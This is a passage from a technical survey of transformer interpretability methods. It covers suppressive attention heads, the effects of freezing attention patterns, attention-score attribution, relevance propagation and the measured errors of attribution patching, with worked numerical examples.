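A logit difference also requires a sensible alternative token to compare against, and outside designed tasks there may not be one. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain errors that small Qwen3 models made on ordinary benchmarks. For each error, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model back to a correct answer. They also required a logit difference above 1, or odds of 2.7 to 1, because running the model in a different number format can shift the difference by up to about 0.5. They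 found suitable pairs for 40.7% of the errors on mathematics problems, but for only 17.0% to 20.8% of the errors on the other three benchmarks.

### A copied answer against a memorized one

In many cases, suppressive heads determine whether a model copies an answer from the prompt or recalls one from training. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied this choice with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the copied answer ("Google") a higher probability than the memorized one ("Apple") on 96% of 10,000 prompts.

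Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers of the IOI circuit, accounted for about 70% of all the contributions in favour of the memorized answer, measured by each head's direct logit attribution for the difference between the two answers. Both attend to the copied answer and lower its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, more than any other head does. They have little effect on the logit of the memorized answer, "Apple", so an attribution for that logit alone would miss the two heads that most favour "Apple" over the copied answer. Ablating both reduced the share of prompts on which the memorized answer won from 4.13% to 0.65%.

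Ortu and colleagues then made these two heads attend five times as strongly to the copied answer, so that they suppress it more. The memorized answer's share of wins rose from 4% to 50%. In the model Pythia 6.9B, strengthening three such heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

The softmax limits what suppression can achieve. In the four-token example, suppose A is the copied answer, B is the memorized one, and a suppressive head subtracts a growing amount from A's logit.

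| Subtracted from A's logit | Copied answer (A) | Memorized answer (B) | Other tokens (C and D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.839 | 0.114 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.644 | 0.269 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.704 | 0.294 |

The probability of the memorized answer, B, rises quickly at first and then levels off at 0.705. Suppressing A frees probability, but the other tokens share it in the ratios they already had, so C gains too. If C's logit had been higher than B's, C would have become the top prediction, and suppressing A further would not have put B ahead of C.

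These values are calculated, and measured curves would be more informative. Ortu and colleagues tried multipliers of 2, 5, 10 and 100 but report results only for 5, which worked best. A ceiling could explain why 10 and 100 did no better, although such large multipliers may also disrupt the model in other ways.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings in both models, but the probability lost by the copied answer often went to tokens other than the memorized one. The paper rewrote the second sentence as a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:") and tested GPT-2 small on 4,329 such prompts. Without intervention, the model predicted the copied answer on 2,171 prompts and the memorized one on 2,158. With the attention of the two heads multiplied by five, it predicted the copied answer on only 175,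 the memorized one on 2,751, and some third token on about 1,400. The paper reports a success rate of 94%, which leaves out the prompts where the model predicted a third token. Across all the prompts, the model predicted the memorized answer on 64%.

Their results also show how easily the choice of scale can mislead. When they replaced the word "Redefine" with other words, the same intervention seemed to work much better with some of them. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their counts.

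| First word | Memorized answer wins, before | After | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 1.9% | 30.8% | 29 | 3.1 |
| Fact Check | 3.4% | 32.1% | 29 | 2.6 |
| Verify | 4.3% | 42.7% | 38 | 2.8 |
| Redefine | 5.0% | 46.2% | 41 | 2.8 |
| Validate | 6.3% | 50.2% | 44 | 2.7 |
| Assess | 6.4% | 49.1% | 43 | 2.6 |

Dotsinski and colleagues concluded that the intervention's effectiveness depends largely on the first word, and suggested that the intervention amplifies the word's own effect. The gain varies from 29 to 44 percentage points. It varies much less in log-odds, where "Review" has the largest gain despite having one of the smallest in percentage points. So most of the apparent amplification comes from the shape of the logistic curve. These gains are in the share of prompts, not in a softmax probability, but the share behaves similarly here because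 a shift in the logit difference changes the winning answer only on prompts where the two answers were close.

Saturation can't explain the result for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the head that strongly favoured the copied answer, or a fivefold increase in the attention of the two heads that most favoured the memorized one, raised the memorized answer's share only from 15% to 22%, a gain of about 0.5 in log-odds, compared with 2.8 in GPT-2 small. Either more heads influence the choice of answer in Llama, or the heads that matter act through later components, so their direct contributions to the logits don't show this influence.

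The effect in GPT-2 small is also narrower than the average suggests. The memorized answer won on most prompts in only three subject areas, which include cars and computers. Many prompts in those two areas contain a product name that begins with the maker's name, such as "Microsoft Office 2007", so the memorized answer is already in the prompt.

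## What is lost when attention patterns are held fixed?

Many methods hold attention patterns fixed, as Elhage and colleagues did when they expanded small models into paths. A head's output is then linear in the residual stream (apart from normalization), but these methods leave out any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends.

### Value, pattern and interaction

Let v_j = W_O W_V x_j be the vector that a head would write if it attended only to position j. The head's output at position i is the sum of these vectors weighted by the pattern. If an intervention changes both the weights and the values, the output changes by exactly

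$$\Delta h_i=\underbrace{\sum_j A_{ij}\,\Delta v_j}_{\text{value part}}+\underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,v_j}_{\text{pattern part}}+\underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,\Delta v_j}_{\text{interaction}}$$

With a frozen pattern, every ΔA is zero and only the value part remains.

Suppose a head gives two source positions an attention weight of 0.5 each. With full attention on the first position, the head would add 4 to some token's logit, and with full attention on the second it would add 0, so it currently adds 2. An intervention then raises the first position's attention score by 2 and its full-attention contribution from 4 to 6. The first weight rises to e² / (e² + 1) = 0.881, and the head now adds 5.28.

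| Part of the change | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 × (6 − 4) | 1.00 |
| Pattern | (0.881 − 0.5) × 4 | 1.52 |
| Interaction | (0.881 − 0.5) × (6 − 4) | 0.76 |
| Total | 5.28 − 2.00 | 3.28 |

A frozen-pattern estimate gives 1.00, less than a third of the true change.

The size of the error depends on what the head would have copied from the other positions. Any weight that the first position gains comes from the second. If the second position also contributed 4, moving attention between them would make no difference, so the pattern part would be zero and the logit would rise by 1.76. If the second position contributed 10, the pattern part would be −2.28 and the logit would fall by 0.52, although the prediction with a frozen pattern is a rise of 1.00.

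A gradient that passes through the attention softmax is more accurate in this case. The slope of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), or 0.25 here, so the gradient estimates an effect of 1.00 from the value and 0.25 × 2 × 4 = 2.00 from the score. The total of 3.00 is close to the actual 3.28 partly because the gradient overestimates the pattern part by 0.48, which offsets some of the 0.76 interaction it omits.

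The interaction does not belong naturally to either the value or the pattern. If the value changes first, it accounts for 1.00 of the rise and the pattern for 2.28. If the pattern changes first, it accounts for 1.52 and the value for 1.76. In DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues split the interaction equally, which averages the two orders and assigns 1.38 to the value and 1.90 to the pattern. These shares add up to the true change, but computing them requires the attention weights and values from both runs.

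### What the induction head shows

Holding attention patterns fixed loses the most when a component affects the output only by directing a later head's attention, as a previous-token head does by supplying an induction head's keys. A frozen-pattern account shows which token the induction head copied, but it doesn't show why the head attended there, and it gives the previous-token head no credit for the match.

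Suppose an induction head has 100 source positions to choose from. The right one has a score of 8, all of it due to what the previous-token head wrote, and the other 99 have scores of 0, so the right position gets a weight of 0.968. If its value would contribute 5 to the correct token's logit at a weight of 1, the head adds about 4.84 from that position. Without the previous-token head's vector in the key, the score falls to 0, the weight falls to 0.01, and the head adds only 0.05 from that position.

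| Method | Estimated contribution of the information in the key |
|---|---|
| Frozen pattern | 0 |
| Gradient through the softmax | 1.24 |
| Exact recomputation | 4.79 |

Unlike in the example with two positions, the gradient also misses most of the effect here, because the weight starts at 0.968, where the softmax is nearly flat.

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, freezing the name movers' attention patterns would remove most of the effect of the S-inhibition heads, because those heads act mainly through the name movers' queries.

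### Saturation in the attention softmax

When one position's score rises by δ and the other scores stay the same, its weight changes from a to

$$a'=\frac{a\,e^{\delta}}{1-a+a\,e^{\delta}}$$

As with a token's probability, the log-odds rise by exactly δ. A small weight therefore reaches one half only when its score has risen by about log(1/a). For a weight of 0.001 that distance is 6.9. The slope at the starting point gives no sign of what happens there:

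| Rise in the score | Actual weight | Weight predicted by the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 0.523 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.011 |

When the score rises by 7, the slope underestimates the increase in the weight by a factor of about 75. The slope also underestimates decreases in weights near 1. A weight of 0.999 falls to 0.477 when its score drops by 7, but the slope predicts 0.992.

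A gradient can also overestimate the change in an attention weight. If a weight starts at 0.5, the steepest point of the curve, and its score rises by 10, extrapolating from the slope gives a weight of 3.0, but attention weights cannot exceed 1.

*Whose Effect Is It?* states the threshold as two bounds. Let a be the starting weight and L = log(1/a). If the score rises by at most L − t, the weight stays at or below about 1 / (1 + e^t), and if it rises by at least L + t, the weight reaches at least 1 / (1 + e^−t). With a = 0.001 and t = 3, a rise of up to 3.9 leaves the weight below 0.05, and a rise of 9.9 or more takes it above 0.95. Almost all of the change happens within this band, which is about 6 wide, and a gradient measured outside it is close to zero.

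### The query and key fix

To estimate the effect of replacing an activation, attribution patching multiplies the change in the activation by a gradient. If the activation is a query or a key, it feeds into the attention softmax, and the estimate can miss the effect when the softmax is saturated. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposes recomputing the softmax exactly and using a gradient only for the rest of the model.

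For a query at position i, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, and save the keys, the attention weights A and the gradient of the output measure 𝓛 with respect to each weight.
2. Run it on the second prompt and save the queries.
3. Combine the second prompt's query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the weights A′ that an actual patch would produce.
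4. Multiply each change in weight by its gradient and add the results:

$$\hat I=\sum_j\big(A'_{ij}-A_{ij}\big)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

Patching the induction head's key changes its attention weight by −0.958. Multiplying this change by the value's contribution of 5 gives −4.79, which is exact because the output in that example is linear in the attention weights. In a full model, the estimate is still approximate because the later layers are not linear.

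Keys take more work because a key at one position affects attention at every later position, so the estimate sums over all the queries that can attend to it. Done naively, the computation grows with the cube of the prompt's length. But replacing one key changes only one score in each row of the attention pattern, and the other weights in that row are all multiplied by the same factor, 1 / (1 − a + a e^δ), where a is the key's original weight and δ is the change in its score. Kramár and colleagues describe a version whose computation grows only with the square of the length, like ordinary attention. Correcting for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

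The correction for attention saturation was tested on Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. In one test on the 12-billion model, the clean prompt was "City: Barcelona, Country:" (answer "Spain") and the replacement activations came from the same prompt with "Beijing". The test ranked every query, key, value and head output by the exact effect of patching it, and compared that with its rank by estimated effect. Without the correction, many queries and keys with large true effects ranked low by estimate. Patching many of these also changed some attention weight substantially, as one would expect if saturation were the cause. With the correction, far fewer components with large effects ranked low.

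Kramár and colleagues intended the estimates as a filter before exact patching, so they evaluated the estimates' rankings, not their sizes. Their results show that the correction finds important queries and keys, but not how accurately it estimates their effects.

The correction also applies only when the patched activation feeds the softmax directly. A previous-token head's output reaches a later head's softmax through the residual stream and that head's keys. When we patch that output, the estimate still uses the ordinary gradient through the saturated softmax, so it has the same problem as before.

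### Methods that freeze patterns on purpose

Researchers often freeze attention patterns deliberately, to isolate one route through the model or to make the attributions add up. In *path patching*, they change an activation only along chosen routes and hold the other routes at their recorded values. Wang and colleagues froze the patterns of all later heads to measure direct effects in the IOI task, but let the name movers' patterns change when searching for the S-inhibition heads.

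Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), hold attention patterns fixed to make every connection linear. They trained a "replacement model" that replaces the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a more interpretable component, a cross-layer transcoder. The graph's nodes are *features*, directions in the model's activations that are active only on certain kinds of input, such as names of aunts. An edge measures how much one feature contributes to a later one. Because the attention patterns are fixed, each edge is a sum over the attention paths that connect the two features.

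*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that graphs built with fixed attention patterns don't show why a head attended to a position or which heads carried a given edge, and that this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph contains a strong edge from "Sally" features on the earlier token directly to the logit for "Sally", but this explains very little because copying "Sally" could hardly work otherwise. A useful explanation would show why the model attended to that token and not to another.

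### Attributing the attention scores

Kamath and colleagues answer this question by decomposing the score before the softmax. The score of source position j for position i is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, up to scaling, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. If one holds either position fixed, the score is linear in the other. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features, to write each residual stream as a sum of feature directions d with activations α and β, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out gives

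$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_{f,g}\alpha_f\,\beta_g\;d_f^\top W_{QK}\,d_g+\text{terms with the bias and the error}$$

Each term in an attention score is the contribution of one query-side feature paired with one key-side feature. In the "Aunt Sally" case, the heads that copied the name combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had moved the information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" token, as the induction mechanism requires, and the scores of these earlier heads came mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding name" features in the key.

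Kamath and colleagues then tested the explanation by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, only where the heads that carried most of the edge (roughly 3% to 10% of all heads) compute their keys. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names of aunts instead. When they also froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that unfrozen heads in later layers start attending to the name when the earlier ones stop.

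The clearest case for attributing attention scores is a pair of questions that differ in one word. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, a feature about whether the statement is plausible receives strong inputs from general features on the word "banana". These inputs differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the different answers. The prompts also differ in which heads carry the inputs. "Concordance heads" attend to "banana" when the color matches, and "discordance heads" attend to it when the color doesn't match. Adding a "red" feature to the queries of these heads and reducing a "yellow" one changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A frozen-pattern account takes the difference in attention as given, so it leaves out most of the computation behind the different answers.

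This method explains attention scores, but a head's output depends on attention weights. A position with a score of 5 gets a weight of 0.993 if the only other position scores 0, and 0.007 if that other position scores 10. Explaining why a head attended to "Sally" may therefore require explaining why other tokens scored low. Kamath and colleagues compute both positive and negative terms for every position, but have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory ones.

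The number of attention paths between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so the researchers' extended graphs connect only features in adjacent layers. This lets them calculate each head's share of an edge, but the attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

Other teams have made similar additions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds query and key features without a sparse autoencoder and reports how much of a score they leave unexplained. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, made by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, that include separate interpretable nodes for attention.

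### Passing relevance through the softmax

One test found that passing credit through the attention pattern can give worse attributions than freezing it, even though freezing it loses so much. This is because the rules for passing credit through the pattern have errors of their own.

The test concerns layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that start from a model's output and pass its value backwards through the layers, dividing it among the inputs at each step. The variant CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants and passes everything through the values. AttnLRP gives half of each product to the weight and half to the value, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax with the rule

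$$R_{Z_j}=Z_j\Big(R_{A_j}-A_j\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big)$$

where Z_j is the score of source position j and R is the relevance. The rule is a first-order expansion, and the result depends on the absolute scores. In the example with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the output is 2, so the first weight receives a relevance of 1. If both scores are 0, the rule passes nothing back to either. If both are 3, the scores receive 1.5 and −1.5, although the attention weights and the output are exactly the same.

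You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared both variants with leave-one-out removal, which masks one token at a time and measures the change in the predicted class's logit. They used BERT-base, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions, fine-tuned to classify sentiment in single sentences (SST) and longer film reviews (IMDB). They correlated each variant's scores with the leave-one-out scores for each text, then averaged the correlations over texts. They also measured the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, where a larger gap is better.

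| Method | Treatment of attention | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | Weights constant | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | Relevance passes through the weights | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | Weights only, values ignored | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |

Holding the attention weights constant more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. AttnLRP had the slightly larger gap on SST. You et al. suggest that the advantage is smaller on IMDB because features in longer texts are more correlated. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention patterns of successive layers and ignores the values, did worst on every measure.

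They also switched between holding the attention weights constant and using AttnLRP's rule, layer by layer. Holding the weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers. On SST, changing a single layer had the largest benefit around layers 6 and 10. In earlier layers, AttnLRP's rule was sometimes better.

They give two reasons why the softmax rule may fail. Equal scores still produce a nonzero weight for every position, so LRP can spread relevance over tokens that had no influence. And when scores are large but similar, the local slope poorly predicts the effect of removing one token. Both errors come from using a first-order rule, so the result is evidence against that rule, not against accounting for changes in the attention pattern. Masking a token changes the attention weights of all the others, and the leave-one-out scores include that effect.

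Splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product causes a further problem, because the attributions depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. take the function x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. If a network multiplies the first two numbers first, halving the relevance at each step gives 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the result is 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and removing any one input reduces the output by 24. They also tested two versions of a small trained attention network without softmax, which classified images of digits and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's attributions for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79.

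DeltaTrace avoids the first-order error by applying the same kind of exact rule to the attention softmax as to the output softmax. When Liang and colleagues removed the highest-ranked words from prompts for Qwen3-8B, the response's score fell faster with DeltaTrace's rankings than with AttnLRP's on 12 of 13 tasks. On MoreHopQA, which requires combining several facts, the deletion score was 0.070 for DeltaTrace and 0.286 for AttnLRP, where lower is better. The exception was a task that asks for eight keys hidden in a long text. The two methods differ in more than their treatment of attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

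### How much of a patch runs through the pattern?

Running a patch twice, once with the attention patterns free to change and once with them frozen, measures how much of its effect comes from changes in attention, without any linear approximation. *Whose Effect Is It?* did this for 78 tasks in six models with between 124 million and 1 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small, Pythia and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The tasks include grammatical agreement, sentiment, facts about cities and indirect object identification (IOI), and each uses pairs of prompts with different answers. The researchers copied the residual stream at one layer and one part of the sentence from a run on one prompt into a run on the other, and measured the change in the log-odds between the two answers. In the frozen run, they replaced the attention weights in all later layers with those of the unpatched run.

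With attention frozen, patching the whole state kept 0.90 of its effect, summed over 18,221 combinations of task, model, layer and part of the sentence. So in these tasks, most of a state's effect on the output travels through values. This is plausible for prompts that differ in a word or two at matching places, because the same heads can attend to the same places in both. The sum also includes states at the last position in late layers, where few attention layers remain to change. This average does not rule out tasks in which the pattern carries most of the effect, as in the induction example.

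Freezing attention removed a much larger share of the effect of learned interventions. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains a direction in the residual stream, usually to produce the other prompt's answer, and copies only the part of the state that lies along it. At most places, copying this part changed the output more than copying the whole state. Freezing attention removed 39% of the summed effect of DAS and 58% of its excess over whole-state patching. The published shares imply that the learned effects were about two and a half times as large in total as the whole-state effects, so freezing removed roughly ten times as much from them in absolute terms.

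The effect of freezing attention patterns varied widely from place to place. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on a film review in which the two prompts differ in an adjective ("sweet") and a verb ("cherished"). Effects are in units of the change in log-odds from replacing the whole prompt. The whole-state figure is either the effect of patching the state alone or the effect it adds when one other part of the sentence is already patched, whichever was larger on the training pairs.

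| Patched state | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last position, after the final layer | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "cherished", the learned direction had more than eight times the effect of the whole state, and freezing attention removed 89% of the direction's effect. The direction had increased attention from the last word to the verb, but copying the whole state did not. No attention follows the final layer, so the direction's larger effect there has a different cause.

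Copying part of a state can change attention more than copying the whole state, because the rest of the state can cancel the change. Let a be the gradient of a head's score with respect to the state and Δ the difference between the two states. Copying the whole state changes the score by a · Δ to first order. Copying only the part along a unit direction d changes it by (a · d)(d · Δ), which can be as large as (a · Δ + |a||Δ|)/2. If a and Δ are perpendicular and their lengths multiply to 20, copying the whole state leaves the score unchanged, but copying only the part along the direction halfway between a and Δ raises it by 10. That is enough to raise an attention weight from 0.001 to 0.957.

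The proof covers the first layer that reads the patched state. In the film review, the rise in attention occurred in a later layer, where attention also depends on what the layers in between compute. In the first layer after the patch, no head's attention rose by more than 0.02.

Freezing attention patterns removed more of the DAS effect on negative-polarity tasks, where a word such as "ever" requires an earlier "no", than on grammatical agreement tasks. It removed 75% of the summed effect at the 4,300 places where DAS changed the output but patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. A frozen-pattern account can therefore predict a model's behavior on ordinary prompts fairly accurately and still mispredict the result of adding or copying a learned direction.

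## How does attribution patching work, and how large is its measured error?

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation it replaces. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all replacements at once using a single gradient. Nanda (2023) presented it in *Attribution Patching* as a quick way to find the components worth patching exactly. The estimate leaves out curvature in every step between the patched activation and the output, so its accuracy varies with the model, the component and the size of the change in the activation.

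### One gradient for every patch

To estimate the effect of patching activations from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one, attribution patching takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save every activation.
3. Run a backward pass on the corrupted prompt, starting from the output measure M (for example, a logit difference). This gives the gradient of M with respect to every activation, or how fast M would change if each number in the activation changed slightly.

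For a component whose activation is a on the corrupted prompt and a′ on the clean one, the estimated effect of the patch is

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_a M(a)\cdot(a'-a)$$

If patching changes a head's output from (0.2, −0.1) to (0.7, 0.3), the change is (0.5, 0.4). If the gradient of the output metric with respect to the head's output is (2, 1), the estimated change in the metric is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4.

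GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, or 30,000 times fewer. He admits the comparison is somewhat unfair, because one could first patch each head at all positions together and then look more closely at the important heads. That first stage would take 1,200 passes, still 300 times as many as attribution patching.

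Attribution patching saves even more computation on connections between components, which far outnumber the components. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the importance of every connection with the same two forward passes and one backward pass. They report that this found circuits better than the existing methods, which patched exactly.

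The estimate for a whole attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads. Estimates for heads in different layers can't be added this way, because part of the change in a later head's output may come from the earlier head, and the sum would count that part twice.

### Where Nanda expected it to fail

A transformer has five kinds of nonlinear step: the attention softmax, the multiplication of values by attention weights, the MLP activation function, normalization and the final softmax. Nanda argues that a linear estimate is worst when a patch moves one of these steps out of saturation, because the estimate then misses a large effect. When a patch moves a step into saturation, the estimate is too large. He considers this less harmful because exact patching will later show that a component scored too high, whereas a researcher may never check a component that scored near zero.

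He therefore expected attribution patching to work for small patches, such as the output of one head, and for components near the end of a circuit. An attention weight that rises from 0.3 to 0.7 should cause little error, because the slope at 0.3 predicts a rise of 0.36, close to the actual 0.4. He expected poor results for whole residual streams, for embeddings, for circuits that depend on a few MLP layers, and for attention weights that move from near 0 to near 1. Neither attribution patching nor exact patching of one activation at a time detects effects that need two changes at once.

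Nanda's test on the IOI task in GPT-2 small mostly agreed with these expectations. The estimates were close to the exact effects for the outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns of heads, and for the output of every layer except the first MLP. They were poor for that MLP and for the residual stream. He believes GPT-2 small uses its first MLP largely as an extension of the token embedding. There are only 50,257 possible tokens, so there is no reason to expect the model to respond smoothly to vectors between two token embeddings.

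Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching can make important components look unimportant when attention saturates or when a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs (cancellation). Suppose a head raises a logit difference by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 0.5 through later components, for a total of 1.5. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −1.9, the estimated total is only 0.1.

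### Curvature along the patch

To see what a gradient leaves out, imagine making a patch gradually. Let δ = a′ − a be the full change in the activation, and let a fraction t of it be in place, so that the output measure is M(a + tδ). Attribution patching takes the slope at t = 0 and assumes that it stays the same until t = 1. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the difference between the exact effect Δ and the estimate as

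$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta+\Phi,\qquad |\Phi|\le\frac{L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M at the starting activation, and δᵀHδ is the curvature along the patch, or the rate at which the slope is changing when the patch begins. The remainder Φ accounts for changes in the curvature during the patch, and L₃ limits how fast the curvature can change.

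In the earlier example, where a component adds 1 to token A's logit and 2 to B's, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.066 in A's log-probability, half the curvature accounts for a further 0.078, and the remainder is 0.009. If the component had changed the logits by half as much, the gradient's estimate would be half as large, the curvature term a quarter as large, and the remainder about an eighth as large. The error therefore shrinks faster than the effect, so attribution patching is most accurate for small patches.

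Zhang and Wang found that the bound on the remainder held for 82% of the pairs of heads and prompts in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It can fail because they estimated L₃ from only three points along each patch, which may miss where the curvature changes fastest. In GPT-2 small, the median estimate of L₃ fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, so the output responds more smoothly to later heads. Gemma-2-2B had no clear trend of this kind.

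### Why researchers suspected normalization

The final normalization cancels changes in the length of the residual stream, so the gradient doesn't capture any part of a patch that points along the stream. Patches to the whole stream usually have such a part. Nanda expected attribution patching to be almost perfect for the residual stream near the end of the model, where hardly any computation remains, and was surprised that normalization "completely breaks things".

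A short calculation gives the size of the effect for a patch of the final residual stream. Let M be the logit difference on the corrupted prompt and M′ the one on the clean prompt. If the two streams are equally long and the angle between them is θ, then with RMSNorm

$$\Delta=M'-M,\qquad \hat\Delta=M'-M\cos\theta$$

Suppose the logit difference is −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one, so the exact effect is 4. Attribution patching's estimate is 3.8 if the cosine of the angle between the clean and corrupted residual streams is 0.9, 3.0 if it is 0.5, and 2.0 if the streams are perpendicular. Holding the normalization scale fixed would give exactly 4 in all three cases, because the streams have the same length. Nanda suggests this as a possible fix, provided that the model does not use normalization as a meaningful part of its computation.

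The problem should be much smaller for a single head, whose output is usually short and almost perpendicular to the stream.

Baroni and colleagues tested whether normalization is the main cause of the errors. They patched the residual stream before each layer on 480 IOI prompts with varied names, places and objects, and compared the estimates with the exact effects in the original GPT-2 small, their version without normalization layers, and the fine-tuned control. If normalization were the main cause, the estimates should have been much better in the model without it.

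The three models gave very similar results. For each layer, Baroni and colleagues summed the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the total for the model without normalization from the total for the control. The difference averaged −0.026, so the model without normalization did slightly worse, but this is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. They conclude that other nonlinear steps probably limit attribution patching.

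The angle between the streams may help explain this result. IOI prompts that differ only in their names probably produce similar streams, and in the example above, the zero gradient makes the estimate miss only 5% of the effect at a cosine of 0.9. Baroni and colleagues didn't report these angles. They also patched only the streams that enter each layer, so every patch still passed through at least one attention layer and one MLP. They did not test the stream after the last layer, where normalization is the only nonlinear step before the logits.

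### Errors on fourteen model-task pairs

Zhang and Wang measured the error of attribution patching in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used IOI, factual recall and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should prefer numbers above 41. They corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping names, and the prompts for the other two tasks by replacing the token at position 3 with a random one. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct next token.

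Their main figure is the *top-5 relative error*. They take the five components with the largest exact effects, average the absolute errors of the estimates for those five, and divide by the range of the exact effects:

$$\text{top-5 relative error}=\frac{\tfrac15\sum_{i\in\text{top 5}}|\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_i|}{\max_j\Delta_j-\min_j\Delta_j}$$

The top-5 relative error is smaller than the typical percentage error of the five estimates because it divides their average error by the range of effects across all components. Suppose the largest exact effects are 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the lowest effect of any component is −0.2. If attribution patching gives exactly half the true value for all five, each estimate is off by 50%, but the average error is 0.25 and the range is 1.2, so the top-5 relative error is 21%.

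The table shows the errors in percent, before any correction.

| Model | IOI | Greater-Than | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.07 | 44.06 | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 35.68 | 68.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80 | – | 41.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.53 | 7.41 | 51.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 19.51 | 53.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.82 |

The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. Factual recall has the largest error in every model where Zhang and Wang tested it alongside another task, while the errors on IOI all lie between 15% and 22%. The random replacement tokens may partly explain this, because they can change the activations more than swapping two names does. But the Greater-Than prompts also had random tokens, and their errors were mostly lower than those for factual recall.

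The lowest figure, 7.41% for Gemma on Greater-Than, is the least certain. Zhang and Wang say they give no results for most other methods on this pair because Greater-Than requires a two-digit number to be a single token, and Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers. They don't explain how they obtained the figure for attribution patching. The next lowest is 14.80%, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on IOI.

They also chose some of the pairs to test a prediction that IOI would have high error in Pythia-410M and low error in GPT-2 small. The two errors differ by only about 4 percentage points, and Pythia's error on factual recall is three times its error on IOI. IOI in Pythia does stand out when one tries to correct the estimates, so the prediction may be a better guide to how hard an error is to correct than to how large it is.

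### How the error depends on what is patched

Zhang and Wang compared different kinds of component in a separate set of measurements. The next table gives the median errors, in percent, over all pairs of components and prompts.

| Patched activation | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Neuron, after the activation function | – | 4.3 |
| Neuron, before the activation function | 32.8 | 35.2 |
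| Residual stream | 42.1 | 45.4 |

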